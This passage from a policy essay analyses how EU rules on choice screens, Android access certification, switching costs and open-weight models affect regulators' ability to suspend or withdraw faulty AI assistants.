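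Conditions for appearing on a choice screen would have little effect on ChatGPT, which finds users without one. Device access gives a regulator more influence over OpenAI, because ChatGPT can't act in other Android apps without functions that Google controls. The European Commission lets Google require a certificate for access to those functions, and this requirement could therefore raise standards at the largest assistant as well as at small ones. The AI Act has the advantage of applying whether or not a company wants anything from the regulator.

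A yearly choice screen gives people a chance to switch assistants after an incident, but on average they would wait six months for it. A regulator could instead order a prompt as soon as it confirmed a serious fault, which would reach people who never think about their assistant. The prompt would have to explain what happened, though, and longer descriptions barely changed people's choices in the browser experiment.

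Such a prompt could also discourage companies from disclosing faults if disclosure led to a message inviting every user to leave. The public learned of last summer's breaches partly because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them. A regulator could limit the prompt to faults that a company had hidden or failed to fix.

The largest benefit for oversight may come from easier switching, even if nobody switches until they have to. Suppose ten million people rely on an assistant with a fault that would do £100 million of harm in a month. If a month without the assistant costs each of them £20 in lost time, suspending it costs £200 million, and the regulator will probably leave it running. If they can switch to another assistant in a few minutes and lose only £2 each, suspension costs £20 million and is clearly worthwhile. Knowing this, the company would have more reason to fix the fault before the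 regulator acted.

The EU's access rules should make suspending Gemini less disruptive, because a replacement will be able to do most of what Gemini does on the phone. Stored memory and connected accounts would still make switching slower, so a rule that let people transfer this information would reduce the disruption further. The replacement also has to run on a different model. If the European Commission withdrew a Gemini model, people who had moved to an assistant that licensed it would lose that assistant too.

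### How more choice could make assistants less safe

People may prefer a less careful assistant. One that asks for confirmation before every payment is slower than one that doesn't, and if asking prevents one mistake in 10,000 payments, most users will never notice the benefit, though they will notice the extra tap every time. Competition for users would then reward assistants that ask less often. Minimum standards for every assistant would prevent this better than information on a choice screen, because they work even if users don't value caution.

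Using several assistants on one phone also increases a person's risk. In the earlier example, spreading people over ten models left the average person's risk unchanged because each person used only one. But if a person gives three assistants access to their email, a fault in any of them can expose it. If each has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year, the person's yearly risk rises to about 3%. This gives some support to Google's objection that opening Android could harm security, although the extra risk affects only people who grant the access.

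Strong checks matter more as the number of assistants grows. The bodies that certify assistants for Android have four weeks to decide on each application. According to Christoph, very few independent experts can assess the most advanced models, and the same experts may be needed for the AI Office's evaluations and the audits that the White House Accord calls for. Unless their number grows, more applications will mean less thorough checks or longer waits.

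Open-weight models make it harder to withdraw a faulty system. If a regulator orders the withdrawal of a closed model, its developer can switch it off for everyone. But other companies may have their own copies of an open-weight model, as Brave does for its assistant Leo, and those copies would keep running. The regulator would have to find each company and deal with it separately. If the maker of a small assistant used an open-weight model to become independent of its supplier, the supplier could no longer recall the model.

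A long list of assistants could also lead regulators to underestimate how much users depend on a few companies. If 12 assistants on a choice screen ran on three companies' models, one faulty model could affect a third of the list or more. Regulators could avoid this mistake by measuring the use of each model as well as each assistant. They would need figures from the companies, because outsiders can't see which model answers a request when an assistant like Copilot chooses among several.
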